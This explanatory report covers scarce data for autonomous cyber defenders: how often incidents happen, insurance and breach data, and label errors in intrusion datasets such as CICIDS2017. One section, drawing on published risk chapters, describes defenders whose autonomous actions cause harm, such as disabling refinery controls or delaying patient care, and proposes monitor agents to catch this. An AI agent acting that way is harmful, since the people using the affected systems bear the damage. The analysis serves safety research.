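# Scarce data on rare cyber incidents and on the harm done by autonomous agents

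## What an autonomous defender does and which records it needs

An autonomous defender is software that detects attacks on computers and acts against them without first asking a person. The standard example is isolating a machine, which means cutting it off from the network so that an attack cannot spread from it. To find out whether a defender prevents more harm than it causes, we need records of attacks, the defender's responses and what happened next. These records are scarce because serious attacks are rare, victims often keep quiet about them, and hardly anyone has recorded the harm done by a defender's own actions. The shortage makes it harder to estimate a defender's risk, train it and test it, and it affects each of these tasks differently.

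The technology is young. *Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2023), a joint report by CSET (a policy research centre at Georgetown University) and the Alan Turing Institute, found that researchers had largely focused on detecting attacks and neglected responding to them, and that nobody had yet put an autonomous defender into operation. Microsoft's Defender security product now has a function called automatic attack disruption, which contains machines and suspends user accounts during an attack without waiting for human approval. It chooses from a short list of ready-made actions, whereas the systems envisaged in the report would compose their own plans.

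Governments want more autonomous defence. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that the US cyber-security agency CISA has seen intrusions across government and critical infrastructure and is urging faster containment and advance authorization. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre envisages agents that find weaknesses and defend them without necessarily needing a person, according to Computer Weekly (2026).

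### From a log entry to an isolated machine

A fictional hospital group has one million login sessions a day, of which 10 on average are malicious. Most of the 10 do little harm because the intruder tries a stolen password, finds nothing useful and leaves. The group expects a serious intrusion, one that closes wards or exposes patient files, about once every 20 years.

Computers keep logs of what happens on them, and each entry, such as a record of a login or a network connection, is called an event. Suppose an intruder tricks a nurse into typing her password into a fake web page. When he logs in with it, the server records the account, the time and the address he came from. He runs a program that lists the other machines on the network, connects to a file server, copies patient files and begins to encrypt the originals. Each step can leave an event if the right logging is switched on. But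 the log doesn't mark which events are the intruder's, and ordinary work produces similar ones. Nurses log in from new addresses, technicians list machines, and backup software reads thousands of files every night.

A detector is a program that scores events, singly or in groups, by how closely they resemble known attacks or how far they depart from normal use. When the score passes a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms, which are harmless cases that the detector marks as attacks. If the hospital's detector wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand, it raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, against at most 10 real attacks. False alarms outnumber real attacks because the base rate, the share of all cases that are attacks, is only one in 100,000.

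A hospital can't disconnect a thousand computers a day, so the defender has to filter the alarms, for example by combining weak signals. A login from a new address means little by itself, but it is more suspicious if a network scan follows two minutes later. Microsoft's system combines signals from machines, user accounts, email and cloud applications into a single case, identifies the machines and accounts the attacker is using, and contains or disables them. After filtering, the hospital's defender isolates 2,000 machines a year, or five to six a day.

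Once sifting has shown where an attacker probably is, the defender still has to decide how to respond. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, the opening chapter of a book he edited, Kott (2023) calls the autonomous defender "a doer, not merely a watcher" and describes a design from a NATO research project. The agent has five functions: sensing the state of the system, planning and selecting actions, negotiating with other agents, executing the actions, and learning from experience. For each problem, a planner proposes one or more responses from a repertoire. A selector checks the proposals against the agent's goals and the technical constraints, removes steps that don't fit the situation, and adds precautions. During execution, the agent monitors the effects and adjusts the plan. When there is no time for these steps, it falls back on simple rules that tie a condition directly to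 an action.

Stripped down, the choice to isolate is a comparison. Let $p$ be the probability that an attacker controls the machine, $L$ the harm that isolation would prevent if he does, and $C$ the harm that isolation itself does. Isolation is worthwhile when

$$pL > C.$$

In an invented example, $L$ is 50,000 dollars. If the machine is an office computer whose loss for an afternoon costs 500 dollars, the defender should isolate it as soon as $p$ exceeds 1%. If the machine is in intensive care and $C$ is 20,000 dollars, $p$ has to exceed 40%. The right response to the same alarm can differ only because $C$ differs. The detector supplies an estimate of $p$, and past attacks give some idea of $L$. The obvious place to look for $C$ is the record of earlier isolations and their effects on the people using the machines.

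Where that record is missing, a vendor can still avoid the cases in which $C$ might be large. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365* quotes a Microsoft manager on the effect of a mistaken isolation: "I've just disrupted operations significantly." Microsoft therefore excluded key systems from automatic disruption when it introduced the function. Its newer option, full automatic isolation, has been in preview since May 2026 and covers only end-user workstations, according to an unsigned blog post, trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview*. For a domain controller, the server that checks everyone's logins, the system blocks particular kinds of traffic and leaves essential functions running. These precautions are sensible, but they depend on the type of machine. An ordinary workstation that a ward happens to depend on that night gets no special treatment unless somebody has excluded it.

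### The harm a defender can do

$C$ covers much more than lost working time. In a later chapter on risk management in Kott's book *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber Defense Agent (AICA)* (Springer, 2023), Ligo, Kott, Dozier and Linkov warn that "the cure might be more harmful than the disease" and distinguish four kinds of consequence. The list goes back to the article *Autonomous Cyber Defense Introduces Risk* (2021), in which Ligo, Kott and Linkov already wrote of "risks of unintended harm" from defenders.

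Functional consequences are damage to the system's intended work, such as when a defender needlessly shuts down a service to avert an attack. The chapter illustrates safety consequences with a defender that responds to a cyberattack on an oil refinery, inadvertently disables critical control systems, and causes an explosion that kills people living nearby. A defender can also have security consequences if it opens a weakness that lets someone else in. The chapter compares the possible damage with the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. Ethical consequences, which in the chapter include moral and unfair ones, can arise, for instance, when a biased algorithm leads a defender to protect some groups of people better than others.

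In a hospital these harms overlap. Isolating a computer in the booking office causes functional harm, but if the computer shows drug orders on a ward, this becomes a safety harm as soon as a dose is late. A defender trained mostly on data from day shifts might isolate night staff's computers more often because their logins differ from most of those in its training data. Patients who come in at night would then bear most of the delays, a risk they have not agreed to. The chapter's general point is that the harm can fall on parties who get no benefit from the defender.

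The paper also gives the example of a defender that might learn to shut down an oil pipeline whenever it detects unauthorized access. On a cold day, a town might need that pipeline for heat. The harm from the shutdown would then depend on the weather, but security logs do not record the weather or the condition of patients on a ward.

### Logs, labelled attacks and labelled actions

The records come in three kinds, each much scarcer than the one before. The first kind, logs, is plentiful. Over 20 years the hospital group would accumulate records of 7.3 billion login sessions, along with everything its machines record about files, programs and connections.

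Labelled attacks are far fewer. A label is a judgement attached to a record about what it shows, such as "attack" or "harmful action". About 73,000 of the hospital's sessions over those 20 years would be malicious, but a session becomes a labelled attack only once somebody has found it and confirmed what it was. In *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, Kott (2018) expected that on military networks very few samples, if any, would carry a helpful label, and that some would be deliberate deceptions by the enemy. Attacks that lead to serious incidents are the scarcest. An incident is an occurrence that harms a system or its users, or breaches their security. The hospital should expect one serious intrusion in 20 years.

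Actions labelled with their consequences are the hardest records to get. The hospital's defender would carry out 40,000 isolations in 20 years, and the software could easily log every one, but each entry would give only the machine and the time. To label an isolation, somebody has to find out what it did on the ward and judge what would have happened without it. The quantity of interest is the added harm, which is the harm that followed the action minus the harm that would have occurred otherwise, and nobody observes the latter. In a related warning about learning from such cases, Kott (2018) notes that an unsuitable action sometimes succeeds. For example, a defender that isolates the wrong machine just as the intruder gives up will seem to have stopped him.

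Microsoft's published figure shows how much labels for attacks differ from labels for the consequences of a response. The company reports a confidence level of 99% or higher for containment actions, based on production data. Confidence here means the precision of its detectors, the share of flagged cases that are real attacks. If that precision held at the hospital, at most 20 of the 2,000 isolations a year would hit a machine that nobody had attacked. It might not hold, because precision depends on what normal activity looks like at each customer, and the trackr.live post notes that Microsoft has not published aggregate false-alarm rates. Even if it did hold, the figure would cover only whether there was an attack. Some of the 20 mistaken isolations would have hit idle machines and done no harm, while some of the 1,980 correct ones may have delayed treatment. Microsoft writes that its experts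 review disruption activity and assess its impact, so it may have records of the consequences, but outsiders who have to judge the risk cannot use them.

The three kinds of record serve different purposes in risk estimation, training and testing.

| | Logs | Labelled attacks | Labelled actions with consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimation | Exposure: how many sessions, machine-years or isolations there were | How often attacks succeed and what they cost | How often an action adds harm, and how much |
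| Training | Examples of normal use | Examples that teach a detector to tell attacks from normal use | Examples that teach the defender when to hold back |
| Testing | Normal activity in which to count false alarms | Attacks new to the defender, in which to count misses | A standard for judging whether its actions did more harm than good |

In the table, "exposure" means the number of opportunities for harm, which is the denominator of any rate. Twenty harmful isolations are a small problem out of 40,000 isolations but a large one out of 100.

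Risk estimation has the strictest requirements for where records come from. A security team can stage an attack and use the records to train or test a defender, but staged attacks are no help in estimating how often real ones occur. Neither is a collection of famous cases, because nobody knows how many unremarkable ones it leaves out. Training can use records from more sources, but it requires many varied records, and still requires new ones after the defender goes into service. Ligo, Kott, Dozier and Linkov point out that a detector's precision often fades as attacks and legitimate software change, so it needs fresh labels repeatedly. Testing requires fewer records than training, but they have to be different ones, since a defender will do well on attacks it was trained on. When only a handful of labelled attacks exist, each one set aside for testing leaves one fewer for training.

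### The 2023 claim about missing data

In the risk-management chapter, Ligo, Kott, Dozier and Linkov discuss a design in which separate agents would monitor autonomous defenders, estimate the risk of their actions, and intervene or repair the damage. Such monitors would need examples of harmful actions. The authors observe that data about rare cyber-security events is, naturally, rare, and that data from which one could infer the added risk and damage of an agent's actions "should be even scarcer". To their knowledge, human-labelled data on the actions, risks and damage of agents was "probably non-existent".

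The remark about rare events is close to a truism. The remark about agents is an inference, as the word "should" indicates, and the chapter reports no search or count to support it. The inference was reasonable, because a defender has to be in service before anyone can record the harm it does there, and the CSET researchers, whose report came out in the same month as the book, had found none in service. Even after deployment, somebody would still have had to notice each harm, trace it to the defender and write it down. Four specialists said they knew of no labelled data, and they hedged the statement twice. Their statement deserves weight as expert testimony from 2023, but it is weaker evidence than a survey that looked for such data and found none, and it needs checking against the collections of harm by AI agents that people have built since. The chapter treats the gap as something to work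 around, chiefly by simulation.

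## Finding and counting records of serious cyber incidents

The hospital group expects one serious intrusion over 20 years, so it can't learn much from its own past. It has to use other organisations' cases, but many cases never become usable records. For that to happen, somebody has to notice the intrusion, recognise it as an attack, write down what happened, disclose it, and code it in a form that matches other records.

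### How incidents drop out of the record

Some intrusions are never noticed because they don't interrupt anyone's work, as when a thief copies patient files and leaves the originals intact. The count of known incidents can therefore level off because attackers have become stealthier, even if there are no fewer of them. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), a research firm's analysis of publicly known incidents from 2008 to 2024, finds that the count stopped climbing around 2013 and links this to attackers switching to slower, quieter methods.

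An attack can also be mistaken for a fault. If a hospital file server fails and a technician restores it from backup without asking why, the incident is recorded as a breakdown. Even when the technician suspects an attack, the evidence may be gone, because many systems overwrite their logs after a few weeks or months. Costs are often missing too. Most incidents in Cyentia's database have no loss figure, and the figures that exist mainly cover direct costs such as emergency response and lawsuits, so the harm from a postponed operation would probably not be counted.

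An incident can't be counted unless the victim tells someone about it, and institutions that have been hacked generally don't publish the fact, according to *Cyber risk and cybersecurity*, a review of the available data by Cremer, Sheehan and colleagues (2022). They want to protect their reputations and avoid liability. Lawsuits in Chubb's markets often follow within days of an incident, according to the insurer's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026). A hospital can't simply hand over an incident file because it may contain patients' names. Armed forces and intelligence agencies keep quiet because disclosure would reveal to the attacker what they can detect.

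The incidents that do become public are recorded in incompatible ways. In August 2025 an attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped its production for five weeks and, by Chubb's account, affected more than 5,000 British organisations. One database could count that as a single incident and another as thousands. Databases also categorise incidents differently. Cyentia files some misuse by insiders and contractors under "trusted relationship", a label that MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attack techniques, reserves for outside parties. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Data* (2026) reports that insurers' old claims systems often lack fields for details such as the method of attack, and that adding them is expensive.

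If $N$ serious incidents occur and $q_1$ to $q_5$ are the shares that survive each of the five steps, the number of usable records is

$$n = N\,q_1 q_2 q_3 q_4 q_5.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that victims notice 80% of intrusions, recognise 90% of those as attacks, record 90% of the attacks they recognise, and disclose 50% of the ones they record, and that 70% of those disclosed are coded in a common form. Of 100 intrusions, 23 reach the database. If a new law then raises disclosure to 75%, the count rises to 34, about 50% more, even though the number of intrusions has not changed. Cyentia suspects a similar effect in its own data, where a growing number of small, accidental leaks may reflect rules that force firms to disclose even minor losses.

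An analyst can estimate the unobserved $N$ from the overlap between two lists of incidents. If one list has 3,000 incidents, the other has 3,500, and 2,100 appear on both, then the first list contains 60% of the incidents on the second. If it also contains 60% of all other incidents, there were about 5,000 in all. This method works only when appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. Two lists drawn from public sources don't meet that condition because both omit incidents that victims kept secret, so the estimate will usually be too low.

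### What each kind of source counts

Some cyber insurance claims don't involve an intruder. Chubb describes a firm that received thousands of legal demands because its website used a tracking pixel, and settled them for about 6.5 million dollars. Chubb's large American clients made about 10 claims per 100 policies in 2025, against fewer than 2 for large clients in Europe and the UK. Chubb attributes the gap mostly to lawsuits, though "large" also starts at a billion dollars of revenue in the US and at half that in Europe. Claim counts can also omit real attacks, because an insurer may not pay a claim if the firm's policy doesn't cover the attack.

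The law typically requires a breach notice when personal data is exposed or, for listed companies, when the effect matters to investors. An attack that stops a hospital's lifts might meet neither test. Cyentia Institute's page *Cyentia’s Cyber Risk Data & Methodology* lists a tracker that uses such notices. It covers about 9,000 incidents and draws on stock-market filings, notices to state attorneys general and news reports.

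Most of Cyentia's work uses a loss database of over 150,000 incidents, which the data company Zywave compiles from breach disclosures, company filings, court papers and freedom-of-information requests. To see what the database misses, Cyentia compared it with incidents that Feedly, a service that scans the web for threats, had picked up in 2024. The median loss among Feedly's incidents was about 30 times the median in Zywave's database for the same year, because journalists tend to cover the most damaging incidents. Cases collected from the news will therefore overstate the typical loss.

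Surveys can reach victims who never disclosed anything. But respondents can only report attacks they know about, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

| Source | What it counts | Denominator | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | Losses and lawsuits that clients report under a policy | Policies in force | Leaves out uninsured firms and uncovered losses; includes disputes without an attack |
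| Breach notices | Incidents that meet a legal test | Organisations under the law, often uncounted | Favours exposed personal data over disrupted services |
| Loss databases from news and filings | Incidents that became public | Usually unknown, so analysts choose one | Favours large, visible cases and countries with strict disclosure rules |
| Surveys | Incidents that respondents remember and admit | Respondents | Non-response, ignorance and loose definitions |
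| Government reports | Incidents that organisations must or choose to report | Known only where reporting is compulsory | Under-reporting; the same case may reach several agencies |

### How often incidents happen

Cyentia's count of publicly reported incidents rose from about 450 a quarter in 2008 to about 3,000 a quarter in 2024. Over the same period, its estimate of a typical organisation's chance of having at least one incident in the coming year rose from 2.5% to 9.3%. The latest figure for healthcare is 9.1%.

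The 9.3% is probably too high for most firms. Nobody knows how many organisations exist in the world, so Cyentia divides by the number already in its incident database, which leaves out every firm that has never had a recorded incident. It calls the result an upper bound and defends it by arguing that firms prone to incidents have probably had one before. As a rough check, if 3,000 incidents a quarter, or 12,000 a year, struck 9.3% of the firms in the database, it would contain at most about 130,000 firms, while the United States alone has millions of businesses.

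Cyentia also compares firms of different sizes with the median across all organisations.

| Annual revenue | Relative probability of at least one incident a year |
|---|---|
| Less than $10 million | 0.60 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 0.67 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 0.80 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 1.20 |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 2.49 |
| More than $100 billion | 3.46 |

By this measure, the largest firms are about six times as likely to have an incident as the smallest. Cyentia also divides the number of incidents by the number of all firms in each size band, and the resulting rate is more than a thousand times higher for the largest firms than for the smallest. The gap is wider partly because a giant company can have many incidents in a year, which raises its count but not its probability of having at least one. Much of the remaining difference must come from the denominator,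 since most small firms never enter an incident database. The annual probability of an incident has more than doubled for firms with revenues below 100 million dollars. It has fallen for firms with revenues above 100 billion, by half according to the study's summary and by a third according to its main text.

Insurers know exactly how many policies they have issued, so they can calculate claim rates. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) reports that the insurer Coalition had a claim rate of 1.54% in 2025, across more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries. Chubb's small American clients made about 1.4 claims per 100 policies, its medium-sized ones 5.2 and its large ones 10.

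For the hospital group, Cyentia's healthcare rate of 9.1% a year would mean an incident every 11 years, Chubb's rate for mid-sized American firms would mean a claim every 19 years, and Coalition's rate would mean a claim every 65 years. None of these rates is specific to intrusions that close wards. Ward closures are hard to hide, so 9.1% is a plausible upper limit on their yearly rate at a typical healthcare organisation, though a large group could have a higher rate. The insurers' rates are less useful here because most of their clients aren't hospitals and many of the claims are small. According to Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), 64% of its closed claims cost the policyholder nothing out of pocket.

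### Whether the data is scarce

The best-known count of cyber datasets comes from a May 2021 search of four academic literature databases, in which Cremer and colleagues got 5,219 hits and ended up with 79 distinct datasets. Restricting the search to English-language journal articles from the previous ten years left 1,581 hits, and removing duplicates left 854. After reading the abstracts and then the articles, the reviewers kept 255, many of which used the same data. Dividing 79 by 5,219 therefore doesn't give a meaningful success rate. Many of the datasets were collections of network traffic or malware for testing detectors, which don't help in estimating how often hospitals suffer serious intrusions or what these cost.

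The actuaries' paper of April 2026 seems to take both sides on whether cyber risk data is scarce. It notes that cyber insurers have historically lacked data of their own, and that little data links an organisation's security weaknesses to its chance of an incident. A few pages later, it describes information on cyber risk as "not as scarce as some believe".

Both statements can be true because they concern different data. Much of the data the paper lists as available describes firms and their attackers: revenue and staff numbers, scans of networks from outside and inside, and chatter on criminal forums. The list also includes incident records with fields for root causes, corrective actions and losses, but most of the loss fields in Cyentia's database are empty.

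Common incidents are well counted. A rate of 1.54% among 100,000 policyholders gives Coalition about 1,540 claims a year. Coalition reports that payments diverted by criminals made up 27% of claims in 2025 and that their frequency fell by 18%. If the number of policyholders stayed about the same, that is a drop of some 90 claims, which is too many to attribute to chance. The overall rate rose by 3%, or about 45 claims, and a count of this size can easily change that much by chance.

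A defender's effect on serious intrusions is harder to detect, even with generous assumptions. Suppose there were 2,000 hospital groups like the fictional one, and half had an automatic defender that halved the rate of serious intrusions. In a year, the 1,000 groups without it would suffer about 50 such intrusions and the others about 25. If 23% of cases reached the database, an analyst would see 11 or 12 from the groups without the defender and about 6 from the groups with it, a difference that chance alone produces fairly often. The analyst would also need to know which groups had the defender, including groups that suffered no intrusion, which an incident database doesn't list.

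Cyentia is more optimistic about significant incidents. It has high confidence that its data represents them well, because they attract attention and leave a fuller record of losses. That is reasonable for attacks that stop a factory or a hospital, but I expect much worse coverage of quiet espionage. The comparison with Feedly can't confirm or rule this out, because Feedly also covers only incidents that become public.

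### What reporting laws will add

Compulsory reporting is meant to get more incidents disclosed. In the United States, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022, but its reporting requirements begin only when CISA issues a final rule. Organisations would then have 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA published a draft in April 2024 but missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and later target dates. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

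The rule could supply a known denominator, which the public databases lack. A security executive interviewed by Poireault (2026) for *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* said it would cover about 316,000 organisations. The draft would also require them to keep logs and other evidence from reported incidents for two years. But more reports won't necessarily mean more serious cases. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, describes a fear among commenters that a broad definition would flood the agency with trivial cases.

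Some incidents could also be counted more than once. A single incident at an American utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026). Sean Cairncross, the White House's cyber director, told reporters that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the new rule to existing ones, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). CISA has also changed its reporting form to use the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, which should make the reports easier to compare with other collections.

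Insurers, hospitals and researchers will see little of what is reported to CISA. The law exempts the incident reports from freedom-of-information requests, and CISA must remove the victim's identity before it shares anything with the public. The U.S. Code's *Title 6, Domestic Security* requires it to publish only a quarterly report of aggregated, anonymised findings. The same law directs CISA's staff to use the incident reports to assess how well security controls work. This is the link the actuaries say is missing, and the agency may one day be able to study it.

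The European Union's NIS2 directive similarly requires organisations in essential and important sectors to send their national authority an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month of that notification. National authorities send anonymised totals to the EU's cyber-security agency, ENISA, every three months. These totals can show trends, but outsiders cannot use them to check how a particular attack unfolded or whether isolating a machine would have stopped it.

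### Why old cases lose their value

A complete file on an intrusion from 2016, even if the hospital could obtain one, would describe different attackers and systems from today's. The ways intruders first get in have changed since then, according to Cyentia's figures, which cover incidents where it could identify at least one method. In 2016, 35% of these incidents involved added hardware, mostly card skimmers on payment terminals, and 30% involved infected USB sticks or similar media. By 2024, those shares had fallen to 10% and 9%, while the share involving attacks on internet-facing applications had risen from 5% to 34%.

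Intruders used valid accounts, often with stolen passwords, in 57% of the 2016 incidents and 46% of those in 2024, and this was the most common method throughout. An old case that began with a nurse's stolen password may therefore still be a fair guide to how an intruder gets in, but a poor one to what happens next. Chubb reports that attackers who use AI agents now compromise several systems within minutes. In an older case, isolating a machine after an hour might have saved most of the network, so an analyst who relies on that case will overestimate $L$, the harm that isolation prevents, for a response that takes an hour today.

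Defences also change. Claims among Chubb's large American clients fell from 26 per 100 policies in 2020 to 9 in 2022, a drop the insurer credits to better security. They then rose to 15 in 2024 and later fell to 10, so an average over those years would not describe any one of them very well.

The newest records are incomplete because some incidents haven't been made public yet. Cyentia's database showed a fall in incidents in the last quarter of 2024, but the fall disappeared when the institute used Feedly's count for that quarter instead. An analyst who relies only on the newest records may therefore conclude that attacks are declining.

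Pooling cases across organisations is usually better than pooling them across decades. Ten years of records from 200 comparable hospital groups would contain about 100 serious intrusions, and so would a single year of records from 2,000 groups. The single year of records is much more useful for a defender going into service now, provided the analyst waits long enough for late reports. But it requires ten times as many hospital groups willing to share their records.

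## Labelling attacks in security logs

Even if thousands of hospital groups pooled their logs, someone would still have to work out which events came from attackers. There are too many events to check by hand. If an analyst needs ten minutes per login session, checking one day's million sessions at the fictional hospital group would take about 167,000 hours. Every labelling method therefore takes a shortcut, and most labelled records have never been looked at by a person.

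### Four ways to label a log

Staged attacks produce labels with the least work. A team attacks a network with the owner's permission and records the time, source address and target machines of each attack. A script then labels every event that matches these records as an attack and everything else as normal. Once the network is running, labelling another million events takes almost no extra work. The usual errors are harmless events that happen to match and attack events that don't.

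In *LMDG*, Mabrouk, Hatem and colleagues (2025) staged 35 attacks on a network of 25 virtual machines and labelled them in finer detail. Their software traces malicious activity back to the program that started it, so it can separate an intruder's actions from those of a nurse using the same machine at the same time. They argue that this method is the most accurate. But it requires knowing which program the attack started from, which investigators are often still trying to find out after a real intrusion.

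Expert review after a real incident produces good labels for the steps that investigators can trace. The review is slow, and Hallaji, Shanmugam and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Study on Semi-Supervised Detection of DDoS Attacks under Class Imbalance* that experts have to repeat it often as attacks change. Reviewers typically err by missing steps, because an intruder may have deleted the evidence or the system may have overwritten it.

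Analysts can save time by labelling similar alerts in groups. *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues, 2025) examines DeepCASE, an alert-sorting tool that works this way. An analyst inspects a sample from each group, and the whole group gets the label of the riskiest case in the sample. One real attack in the sample can therefore cause many harmless alerts to be labelled as attacks.

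Careful experts can also disagree about where an attack ends. In a port scan, an attacker sends test messages to a machine to find out which services it offers. *Towards a better labeling process for network security datasets* (2023) gives the example of a scanning tool that sends one message, which the operating system automatically resends twice. One expert might count all three as attack messages, and another only the first.

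Signature matching compares events with patterns from known attacks. It takes little work per event, but someone has to update the patterns. According to Feng and Sakurai (2025), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, it is accurate on known attacks but misses new or altered ones and can flag harmless traffic that looks similar. A detector trained on the resulting labels will tend to repeat these mistakes.

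A language model can read an event in context, propose a label and give a reason for it. This costs more per event than matching signatures but much less than having an expert label it. The model's typical error is a plausible misreading, which it may repeat across thousands of similar records.

### CICIDS2017

CICIDS2017 is a collection of network traffic that the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded over five days on a test network, with simulated users and staged attacks. It is still one of the most widely used datasets for testing detectors. It has over 2.8 million flows, each summarising the messages two machines exchanged over one connection. Only 36 flows are labelled "Infiltration", in which a compromised machine inside the network contacts the attacker, and 11 are labelled "Heartbleed", an attack that reads a server's memory through a flaw in its encryption software.

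The institute labelled the flows by address and time window. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) retraced how the institute had built the dataset and found errors at several stages. The program that assembled the flows treated a connection as finished when one side closed it, although both sides have to close it. The remaining messages became separate flows with the same label, and these fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset.

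The labelling rule also counted a connection as an attack if its machines and timing matched those of an attack, even when the attacker sent nothing over it. About two-thirds of the infected machines' attempts to reach their controller were rejected, but the rule still labelled them as bot attacks. It also labelled some attack flows as normal because their sender and receiver were swapped.

Engelen and colleagues rebuilt the flows and moved connections in which the attacker sent no data into a separate "attempted" category, which they treated as normal in their tests. They trained the same type of detector on the old and new versions of the data. The table gives its F1 score, which is high only when a detector catches most attacks of a class and rarely reports that class wrongly.

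| Attack class | Flows before | Flows after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bot | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Web, password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Web, cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Web, SQL injection | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Infiltration | 36 | 32 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Heartbleed | 11 | 11 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Overall accuracy was 99% both times, because normal traffic and a few very common attacks dominate the total. The Heartbleed improvement means little because the test used a quarter of the data, which included only about three Heartbleed flows. Detecting one more flow raises the detection rate by about 33 percentage points.

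The jump for bots also needs careful interpretation, because many of the flows that had confused the detector no longer counted as attacks, which made the task easier. The detector had also learned to recognise bots by signals that have little to do with their behaviour. On the old data it used the message that refuses a connection, and on the new data it partly used the absence of that message.

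Relabelling the failed connections makes sense for a detector that judges each connection separately. But repeated failed attempts to reach a criminal's server are good evidence that a computer is infected, which matters to a hospital deciding whether to isolate it. I would keep "attempted" as its own label and let each user decide how to treat it.

In a second audit, *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* (2023), Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues found duplicated messages, messages in the wrong order, and attacks that the institute had carried out but not labelled correctly. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) calls the resulting change in measured performance substantial.

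The corrections also contained an error. Lanvin (2023) reported in *Fixes for labelling scripts*, a note to Engelen's public code repository, that the new scripts deleted flows with empty fields. A flow with only one message has empty fields because there is no interval between messages to measure, and port scans produce many such flows. As a result, almost half of the port-scan flows had lost their label.

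Engelen's corrected version of CICIDS2017 has about 159,000 port-scan flows. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* also removed exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels, which left 7,695. It excluded Infiltration and Heartbleed from all its experiments. A good result on CICIDS2017 may therefore come from a test that left out the rarest attacks.

### Why times and addresses mislead

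Suppose the hospital hires a red team, specialists who test a network by attacking it with permission. The team controls a ward computer from 14:00 to 15:00. At 14:40 it uses a stolen password to get into a file server, where it leaves a program that copies patient files at 15:30.

A rule that marks everything from the ward computer during that hour as an attack will mislabel the nurses' drug orders. It will also label the copying as normal, because that happened later, on another machine. A detector trained on these labels would learn to flag the ward's work and miss the theft.

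Widening the rule to cover every compromised machine catches more of the attack but also more ordinary work. Researchers have had this trouble with OpTC, a dataset that the US defence research agency DARPA released in 2020. It records three staged attacks on a simulated network of 1,000 workstations, but it comes with written reports of the attacks instead of labels on individual events. In *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, Larroche (2026) compared three studies that had each made their own labels. They counted 21,641, 21,731 and 21,872 malicious connections, although they were meant to be labelling the same exercise.

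The reports are incomplete. Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud (2025), in *A New Hope for DARPA OpTC*, found six undocumented machines that had contacted the attackers' server much as the known victims did. They also scored a detector called Flash against different sets of labels for the same workstation. Flash's precision, the share of its alarms that were right, was 0.13 with its own developers' labels and 0.98 with Majorczyk and colleagues' labels, but the share of attacks it caught fell from 0.95 to 0.73. Repairing errors in the logs changed the detectors' results little.

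### The Los Alamos logins

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Comprehensive, Multi-Source Cyber-Security Events* covers 58 days of activity on a real network with 12,425 users and 17,684 computers. It contains 1.05 billion login events, according to *Lateral Movement Detection Using User Behavioral Analysis* (2022). A red team was active during that period, and the file of its known logins has 749 entries. That is about one login in 1.4 million, a base rate about 14 times lower than the hospital's.

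Each entry gives the time, the account and both computers, so it identifies a particular login and avoids the errors of a broad time window. The "attack" labels are probably mostly right, but the "normal" ones are less certain. According to *Comprehensive, Multi-Source Cybersecurity Events*, a guide to the dataset from the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, the data's creators warned that there may be other signs of compromise they had not checked.

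The 749 entries are also much less varied than one might expect from so many. They come from a single intrusion, and almost all start from the same computer. A detector could score well on this data by flagging activity from that computer, but this would not help it find attacks on another network, such as a hospital's.

None of the labelled attacks happened after day 30. Yet the developers of one detector, Jbeil, reported training it on roughly the first 49 days and testing it on the rest, which should have contained no labelled attacks. A replication study cited by Larroche concluded that the developers had probably not used the original labels.

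### Undetected attacks become normal examples

In most logs, "normal" only means that nobody found anything wrong. For example, Fraunhofer FKIE's *Unified Host and Network Dataset* describes a later Los Alamos dataset, which covers about 90 days, as having "no (known) attacks".

Suppose the hospital's staff find six of the ten malicious sessions on an average day. The other four are labelled normal in the training data, about 1,460 a year. They are a tiny share of the normal examples but 40% of all the attacks. They are also likely to resemble one another, because current methods miss them. A detector trained on this data may then learn to classify such attacks as normal.

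The same labels can make a better detector score worse than an old one. If the new detector catches all ten attacks, the test counts four of them as false alarms. The old detector catches only the six familiar attacks and gets a perfect score, so the hospital might keep it.

### When the labels are worse than the detector needs to be

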